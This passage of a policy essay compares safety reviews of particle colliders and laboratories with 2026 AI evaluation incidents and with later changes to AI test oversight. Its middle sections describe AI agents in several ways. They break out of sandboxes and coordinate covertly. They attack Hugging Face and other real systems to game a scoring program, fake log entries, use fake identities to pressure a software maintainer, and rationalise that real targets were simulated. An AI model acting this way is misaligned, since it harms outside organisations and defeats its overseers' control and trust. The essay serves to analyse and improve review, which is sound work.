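A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they checked them all as closely as the leading journals do. The supernova argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw. Weapons designers at Los Alamos made a mistake of this kind in 1954, when they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The Castle Bravo bomb exploded with 15 megatons of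 energy instead of the four to eight they had predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues assumed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would then have to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. If the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure and that the 2008 report should not be the final word.

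Most of the disagreement is over P(X|not A), the probability of a disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Nobody knows how to measure it, so the formula cannot show who is right, and each side has to defend its own estimate. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues argued similarly that the gaps in the lunar and supernova arguments did not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely to exist. A physicist who put P(X|not A) at one in a billion would get a total risk of about one in a billion in the example above, almost the same as the reported figure.

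Several separate arguments for safety are better than one. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised the layered case against a black hole disaster for this reason. The layers are not fully independent, though, because the same physicists built them using some of the same theories.

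Experiments can test the assumptions too. Results from RHIC supported the view that collisions between heavy nuclei are too hot for strangelets to form, and Ellis and colleagues planned to check this with the first thousand or so such collisions at the LHC.

### Publicity as the trigger

Public alarm prompted safety reviews of colliders, much as accidents had prompted safety rules for chemistry laboratories. It led directly to the 1999 review, and CERN commissioned its 2003 report because it expected the same questions. Physicists had sometimes considered the risks without public alarm, as the Berkeley committee did. In 1983, when RHIC was still a proposal, Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated that cosmic rays had already produced far more of the collisions that might trigger vacuum decay than any collider would. But Jaffe and colleagues knew of no earlier detailed study of what a dangerous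 strangelet would do.

The publicity that prompted the review also came late. Jaffe and colleagues believed that a dangerous strangelet, though still extraordinarily unlikely, was more likely at the lower energies of older accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN than at RHIC. Those machines had been colliding heavy nuclei for years before newspapers took an interest in RHIC, so by the committee's own reasoning, the most dangerous experiments had gone ahead before anyone examined the hazard in detail.

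The reviewers came almost entirely from particle and nuclear physics, which was partly unavoidable because few others could check the calculations. But physicists have no special authority on how much risk the public should bear, and the Brookhaven committee made its worst mistake on that question. Kent wanted society to agree on limits on acceptable risk in advance, through a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends assigning one team to argue for safety and another to find flaws. None of the collider panels was assigned to find flaws.

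Kent did it informally. The Brookhaven physicists thanked him for his comments, and CERN helped fund his 2003 paper. But by the time the committee corrected its report, Brookhaven had used the original to reassure the public. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

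## AI tests that reached real people and systems in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI evaluators had dozens of small accidents to learn from, unlike the physicists who reviewed colliders. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. The report assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. Its evidence included METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

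Eighteen of the 44 cases came from METR's own tests, 24 from documents that companies published, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. In five, the deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the record of its actions, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents "if applied". METR could not rule out that companies had missed or not reported much worse incidents.

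By May, evaluators therefore had good reason to expect that agents would sometimes cheat and hide it. Monitoring was the obvious protection, but most of the tests that went wrong that summer lacked adequate monitoring.

### Precautions and permission

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) all ran their hacking tests with the usual misuse filters switched off. The only remaining safeguards were the sandbox and whoever was monitoring it.

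OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to keep agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI shut its agents out of its own systems but deliberately gave them live internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would.

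None of the main accounts of the incidents from OpenAI, AISI and Meta mentions an independent body that had to approve a test before it began. OpenAI's hacking tests stopped for repairs in early July, and the company approved the restart itself. AISI itself judged internet access to be an acceptable risk. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned how Meta authorised weaker safeguards during tests. On this evidence, a hacking test of an unreleased AI model received less independent review than an experiment that makes salmonella glow does.

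### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The events that led to OpenAI's best-known incident began on 12 May, according to the company's technical report. An agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time.

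On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the shared software service. The next day a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The agents kept using the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. The company took it offline, closed the known security holes and resumed testing on 7 July.

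These repairs dealt with faults in the software but not with the agents' habit of looking for them. People had seen the agents' messages, but the leaders who handled the crash did not know how significant the messages were. A warning had also failed to reach everyone who needed it at Texas Tech, where news of a 30-gram mistake with explosives never left the research groups.

Some of the warnings had also involved outside users and systems. In May, agents had used login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In a separate incident earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it to exchange messages. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company did not disclose this for weeks.

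### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests that resumed in July used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

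Some of the tasks were impossible, though nobody had intended this. The weakness was real, but no one could use it to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it gives

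(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Time may explain part of the difference, since an agent that never finishes its task has longer to find the others.

On 8 July, stuck agents began leaving messages for one another again. By 13 July, about 1,200 of these agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked out the flags within hours. But they had also read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

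AI agents looked for ways to deceive the scoring program and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. About 700 agents joined an attack on the platform. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private code and a limited amount of internal data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and later into part of OpenAI's own research network.

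METR read the agents' reasoning and found that they had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. A few agents refused to take part. One decided not to harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when another posted the word "GO". An early report in July by Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents may not have thought of their work as cheating, and cited a Hugging Face employee who said the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

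OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet, and the company connected them to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and the alarm on 27 June had not stopped the test.

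Before the restart, a reviewer could have asked whether every task had a solution and what an agent would do if it found none. OpenAI's past results showed which tasks no model had solved. A reviewer could also have asked what the isolated agents still shared, because agents had been leaving messages on the shared service since May. Nobody could have listed every security hole in advance, because even the software's makers did not know about some of them. The scale of the cooperation would also have been hard to predict. Some agents recruited others for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks.

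METR set out the limits of its findings at length. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, starting on 26 June, and could remove confidential material from their report. The agreement did not cover the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

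The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These AI readers made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable because it comes largely from a simple text search. The account of the attacking agents' motives depends much more on what the AI readers selected and how they summarised it.

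### The British test

AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI disclosed its own. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 19 in total by AISI's count. The figures for individual models can be derived from AISI's totals.

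| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Later agents found and used the accounts and public messages it left behind, so the runs were not independent. The 44 clean runs are also weak evidence of low risk, because even if all five models had the same risk, the rule of three would put its upper limit at about 7 percent.

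In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only the alertness of individual people had prevented a worse outcome.

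AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a closed system. It had judged that access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Similarly, nobody had reinspected the Birmingham smallpox laboratory as its work changed.

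The instructions were also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the need for clearer instructions "was not clear in advance", partly because of how the developers had trained the models.

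This defence is only partly convincing. The same technical report calls social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) "a recognised component of cyber tradecraft", and AISI wanted to know what its agents could do with a real attacker's resources. AISI could have worked out beforehand that agents doing everything a human attacker might do could reach almost anyone on the internet. The details were harder to foresee, since AISI had never before seen a model aim social engineering at real people.

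A trial run of the task might also have exposed an error in the prompt that, in some runs, led the agent to believe it could not succeed without breaking the rules. This error does not fully explain the agent's behavior, because in other runs it had all the information it needed and still targeted outsiders.

### One contractor, three developers

The other incidents all happened in tests by Irregular, a company that builds simulated attacks and runs AI developers' models through them. It typically runs thousands of simulations and delivers the results within two or three days. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six runs.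 The models' prompts incorrectly stated that they had no internet access.

- Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website. In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time it eventually recognised that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early on, the model noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
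- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these break-ins dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

Two other developers then disclosed incidents at Irregular. OpenAI said that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organisation's system. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other organisation's internal systems.

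Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic generally did, would probably have missed the problem. It occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 4 percent chance of including any of them. It would have been far easier for an engineer to try opening an outside web page from the test machine before any model used it. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which suggests that neither had verified that it was closed.

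The matching name was harder to prevent. Irregular had checked for real companies with that name but missed an obscure website, and someone can register a new site with the same name at any time. The name would have done no harm if the connection had been closed. Probably nobody would have predicted that a model would treat the correct date as proof of a simulation.

### Configuration or behaviour

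Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames the test set-up. It argues that the three developers' disclosures all concern one underlying problem, that the models mistook a real website for part of the exercise, and that the website was easy to break into. Irregular therefore sees nothing notable in any particular model's behaviour. On 30 July Anthropic took a similar view of its own three incidents, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

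Critics found Irregular's account evasive. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," the computer scientist Alan Woodward said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total, and its explanation of the matching name covers only one of the three incidents Anthropic described.

On 31 August Anthropic put more emphasis on the models' behaviour. It still saw a failure of operational security, but added two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic called its investigation preliminary, but the revised account deserves some weight because it reflects badly on the company's own product. OpenAI likewise concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of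 alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

The two explanations are compatible. In a simple model, the chance that a run harms an outsider is

P(harm) = P(way out) × P(attack | way out)

The first term is the chance that the agent has a route to the outside world, and the second is the chance that an agent with a route uses it to attack someone. If each chance is one in 100, one run in 10,000 is harmful, and halving either chance halves that rate.

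In Irregular's tests, a mistake gave agents a route to outsiders, and Irregular says agents used it to attack someone in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. AISI gave its agents a route on purpose. The Hugging Face attack fits the formula least well, because the agents created their own route. Better-behaved agents would have lowered both the chance that a route existed and the chance that it was used.

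Anthropic also tested whether training could produce such behaviour. It trained a model on 80 flawed exercises, most or all of which the model could pass by cheating. In simulations where another AI model played the outside world, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as serious. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it dangerous in other ways, but it does not prove that such training caused the real incidents.

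OpenAI's strongest evidence that the set-up matters came from a test it created after the attack. Running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks more than a hundredfold. This finding is of limited use to evaluators because they remove safeguards on purpose.

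## What AI testers changed after the 2026 incidents

After the incidents, OpenAI and AISI stopped some of their most dangerous work, tightened their containment and monitoring, and then resumed much of it. The new barriers probably make the same accidents less likely, but they don't establish who decides whether a test may run. Closing a network connection limits what an agent can do during a test, whereas a reviewer can ask beforehand whether the test needs the internet, whether its tasks have solutions, and whether a safer test would answer the same question.

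### The first pauses

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code. The company then "worked through each workload individually" (each computing job, such as a training run or a test) to decide what could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

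This was close to prospective review, because somebody examined each job and could keep it stopped. OpenAI does not say who did this, or whether they were independent of the researchers who wanted to restart the jobs. The examination was also part of recovering from an attack, so a test proposed two months later would not necessarily get the same scrutiny.

On 7 August OpenAI paused more work, this time because Astra, a model then in development, had done so well in tests that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. The pause covered all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

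*Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that researchers had determined that Astra was a critical risk. OpenAI's own wording was more cautious. It had paused because of a suspicion about a model that took no part in the attack, so the pause was partly due to foresight. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains the threshold, in December 2023, but it was still raising its security requirements in August 2026, partly because of what had happened in July.

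By 18 August OpenAI had also gone two weeks without using reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while staff did smaller runs and looked for evidence that the model would behave as intended. Camp Detrick's staff similarly prepared for large cultures by rehearsing with harmless bacteria. A small training run is a less faithful rehearsal, because a model may gain abilities in the large run that it never showed in the small one.

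AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests too. Like OpenAI, it decided for itself when to stop and what it had to fix before restarting.

### The September near miss

OpenAI stopped its most capable models again on 20 September. An agent doing a training task that involved searching for information had found a fault in the set-up of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. Automated monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's documents.

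The agent had only limited internet access, yet OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. In June, on-call staff had let a hacking test continue after a security alarm, so the company had evidently become much more willing to stop work over a near miss.

It was still slow to stop the job itself. Under a rule OpenAI described in August, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. Two and a half hours is five times that limit, assuming the rule covered this alert.

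OpenAI now has a central system, the Control Room, that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding what to do, a faster cutoff would have made little difference. Settling in advance who may give the order, and on what evidence, would help more.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

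A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. For a training run, the main claim might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. An illustrative case could rest on three supporting claims:

- The agents cannot reach the internet. The evidence might be a week of attempts by other AI models to get out.
- If an agent does get out, monitors will notice within 15 minutes. The evidence might be a series of staged escapes.
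- Staff will stop the run within half an hour of an alert. The evidence might be drills, along with the record of real alerts.

A reviewer would then look for the weakest claim. After 20 September, that would be the claim about staff, because a real alert had taken far longer to resolve. The reviewer could easily see this weakness in the written case, but not in a general assurance that the run is well monitored.

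Even a good safety case needs a reviewer who can reject the experiment and is not one of the researchers who want to run it. Otherwise, the experiment has had a hazard analysis but no independent review. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into firm practice.

The guidelines are about training runs, so they would cover the notes that agents began leaving for one another during training in May. A requirement limited to training would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because they were taking a test.

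### The British institute resumes

AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes that AISI had promised in August and had now made: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, supported the work. AISI called the work a first phase, with more to do.

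The new arrangements include automated checks before each run. With little effort, these could catch mistakes such as the open connection in Irregular's tests. They also run again when a test changes, unlike the single inspection of the Birmingham smallpox laboratory.

But an automated check can only test for conditions that somebody thought to specify. It can help verify containment, for example by confirming that an agent has no internet access. It can't determine whether an experiment is worth the danger, so it would support a review only if a person also examined the plan and could refuse it.

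The promise to reassess test design comes closer to review. The internet access that AISI allowed in July and the error in its prompt were both part of the test's design, and an independent reviewer might have questioned either. AISI also said it was improving how it makes decisions about risk during tests. The NCSC provided outside expertise, but for securing a test rather than approving it.

On 12 October AISI set out its plans for the rest of the field in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). In a speech on 22 September, the prime minister had committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. AISI argued that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. It proposed to work with them on good practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but said it was "not seeking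 to mandate requirements".

There is a case for relying on best practice rather than detailed law, because nobody yet knows which practices work best and a law could lock in the wrong ones. Cook-Deegan made the same argument about recombinant DNA. But NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, and a developer that ignores AISI's best practice would lose nothing comparable.

Britain has also tried voluntary review before, through the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group. After Janet Parker's death, Shooter recommended making notification compulsory. AISI itself runs the kind of hazardous tests that such practices would govern. This experience makes its advice more useful, but somebody else would be better placed to judge whether AISI follows it.

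### Advice for the person who authorises the test

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers tests of hacking ability in which agents can run code, use passwords or reach networks, or in which testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, including chief information officers and chief information security officers.

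ASD advises these organisations to carry out threat modelling, a method that security engineers use to work out how an attacker might get into a system. Normally they imagine an intruder. In an AI test the likely attacker is the agent being tested, which already has some of the access that an intruder would have to steal. The following example is an illustration of how the method might work for a hacking test:

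1. List everything the agent can use, such as a practice network, a service for installing software and a password for that service.
2. Ask how the agent could misuse each one. It might leave messages for other agents on the software service, or exploit a fault in it to reach the internet.
3. Identify who could be harmed. That might be the tester, another customer of the same service or a stranger whose website resembles the target.
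4. Decide what would prevent the misuse. The tester could replace the service with a fixed copy of the necessary software, for example, and use a password that expires after an hour.
5. Ask what would happen if that precaution failed, and who would notice.
6. Give the analysis to the person who authorises the test. That person can approve it, remove one of the tools or refuse.

The procedure is close to a chemical plant's hazard and operability study. The last step could turn it into prospective review. Review by a security chief who did not design the test and has the power to stop it fits the definition, even though the chief and the experimenter share an employer. WHO's biosafety committees are about as independent.

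The value of the leader's approval would depend largely on how carefully they read the analysis, since signing a form that nobody has questioned adds very little. The person who authorises a test may also want its results, perhaps because a product launch depends on them. ASD's publication is guidance, so an organisation may follow all, some or none of it.

ASD also tells testers to test their emergency shutdown before they need it, and warns them not to rely only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. In the incidents, Irregular's prompts had told models that they had no internet access when they did.

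### Reviews between stages at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the company's fullest account of who decides whether a model moves forward. According to 日本時事新聞, the company divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in isolation. In internal deployment, employees use it for their ordinary work. In external deployment, the public or selected customers get it. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or postpone a release if the evidence falls short.

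OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a safety and security committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. The advisory group existed before the incidents. According to an earlier OpenAI update, it reviewed reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and advised the leadership on whether the model was safe to deploy. Under the new arrangement, a formal review takes place before employees start using a model in their ordinary work.

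Before a model leaves its isolated environment, OpenAI tests how closely its behaviour matches what the company intended and how easy it is to monitor. A model that writes down its plan to cheat, for example, is easier to catch than one that doesn't. This is a sensible point for testing, because a model outside that environment can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

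However, the reviews would not have caught the July attack, which happened in the research stage, before the first review. OpenAI also did not plan to release the main model involved, so it might never have been reviewed. The 2011 review of the ferret experiments came too late as well.

OpenAI itself gives good reasons to consider this research dangerous. The models have not finished their safety training, and researchers may run them on a far larger scale than customers do. For example, the company used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. Training also involves enormous numbers of actions that no one checks individually. At this stage OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It could close much of the gap by making its September documentation compulsory and extending it to hazardous tests.

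OpenAI's arrangements for reporting problems look stronger. The company says it investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not harm results, and lets any employee propose an incident for publication. Such a system could have spread the news of the 30-gram mistake at Texas Tech, if somebody had chosen to use it. When staff disagree about publishing an incident, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides, so the company still controls what outsiders learn.

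Outside testers examine OpenAI's most capable models before public release. In August the company promised to recommend security controls to these testers for their riskier work. It could instead give them a model only if they adopt the controls, much as NIH made following its guidelines a condition of funding. That requirement would not change the company's own tests.

### Investigations from outside

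METR has proposed independent investigations into the root causes of incidents like these. Its own inquiry at OpenAI is a good argument for such investigations and for giving investigators more power, since OpenAI decided what METR could examine.

The US Chemical Safety Board is one possible model for investigating AI incidents. It can investigate without being invited, and at Texas Tech it traced the causes as far as the funding agency and OSHA's own rules. A similarly independent investigator of AI incidents could have asked about the warnings in May as well as the attack in July. Its inquiry would still come after the event, so it would help prospective review mainly by giving reviewers better questions to ask about the next test.

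### Governments and courts

The US government has concentrated on testing models before release. An executive order signed on 2 June, before the July attack, called for a framework to assess the hacking ability of advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the framework by early August and that participation is voluntary. Developers who take part may have to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

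The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves no outsider to catch errors. Liu suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, and leaving the final decision with the government.

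That could make the assessment of a model more reliable, but no safer for outsiders, because a scheme that needs more hacking tests creates more hazardous experiments. The government's testers need review as much as a company's do. Agents run by AISI, a state body, tried to plant malicious code in a public software project.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would go further by creating government hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level. The levels would be modelled on biosafety levels and on DOE's categories for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. According to the proposal, outsiders usually get involved only after something has gone wrong.

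Examiners inside a company could see a test before it started, and if they could also stop it, they would provide the advance review that is mostly missing today. The proposal ties stronger protection to riskier models, but its hazard levels should also depend on the test, just as a biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. The same AI model is much less dangerous when it answers written questions than when it has a command line, a network and no safeguards.

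OpenAI wants compulsory rules, which the British state's own evaluator is not seeking. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). The company says it will support state laws until Congress acts. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the Hugging Face attack as evidence for stronger standards. Its proposals include requiring developers to secure their systems and helping public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Requiring an outside body to approve hazardous tests would go further than these proposals.

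California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If courts accept that argument, developers will have a stronger financial reason to look for hazards before a test. They may also become reluctant to write those hazards down, because plaintiffs could use a hazard analysis that a manager ignored as evidence against the company. A law requiring a written analysis would reduce the temptation to leave hazards unrecorded.

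Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

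The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could act on the dangers of a model that a company sells, but not on a test in which an unreleased model attacks somebody. The agents that broke into Hugging Face affected outsiders without ever becoming a product, whereas the usual case for a research exemption assumes that an experiment affects few people until it leads to one.

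### The six questions applied

The table applies the six questions about a review body to the main measures. "Unclear" means there is no clear public answer.

| Question | OpenAI's job-by-job clearance, after July | OpenAI's training guidelines, 28 September | AISI's resumed tests, 1 October | ASD's guidance, 12 November | OpenAI's stage reviews, 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | Restarting a paused job | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Every run, for the automated checks | Higher-risk tests of hacking ability | Moving a model to staff use or release |
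| Who reviews? | OpenAI; which staff is unclear | Unclear | AISI; the NCSC supported the changes | Leaders of the testing organisation | OpenAI; its advisory group may check, and a board committee oversees |
| What must the experimenter submit? | Unclear | Safety documentation, ideally a safety case | Unclear | A threat model, if the organisation follows the advice | Evidence about the model and its safeguards |
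| Can the reviewer refuse? | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if the leader has authority over the test | Yes |
| Does a changed experiment return? | Unclear | Unclear | The automated checks repeat before each run | Unclear | At the next stage; otherwise unclear |
| Do near misses reach the reviewer? | Unclear | The guidelines cover investigations of incidents | Monitors watch each test; the rest is unclear | ASD advises learning from incidents | The advisory group settles disputes about publishing them; otherwise unclear |

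## Why rules came late in most cases and early in a few

Somebody had usually noticed the hazard before the accident. Fricke advised microbiologists against mouth pipetting in 1919, Robert Wilson objected to stacking material by hand before Harry Daghlian died, and OpenAI staff saw agents leaving notes for one another weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A good explanation of late rules therefore has to account for why such warnings had so little effect. People may not have known how likely an accident was, or they may have misread the warnings. Those making the decisions may not have been the ones an accident would harm. Or perhaps nobody with the authority to stop the work was paying attention.

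### What a clean record hides

People can't write a rule against a hazard they don't know about. Marburg is the clearest example, because the virus was new to science.

More often, people knew about the hazard but thought an accident too unlikely to matter, and their own experience seemed to confirm this. Suppose that 200 laboratories each run a procedure 100 times a year, and that each run has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious accident. Together they have about ten accidents a year. But the chance that any one laboratory gets through ten years without an accident is

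(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

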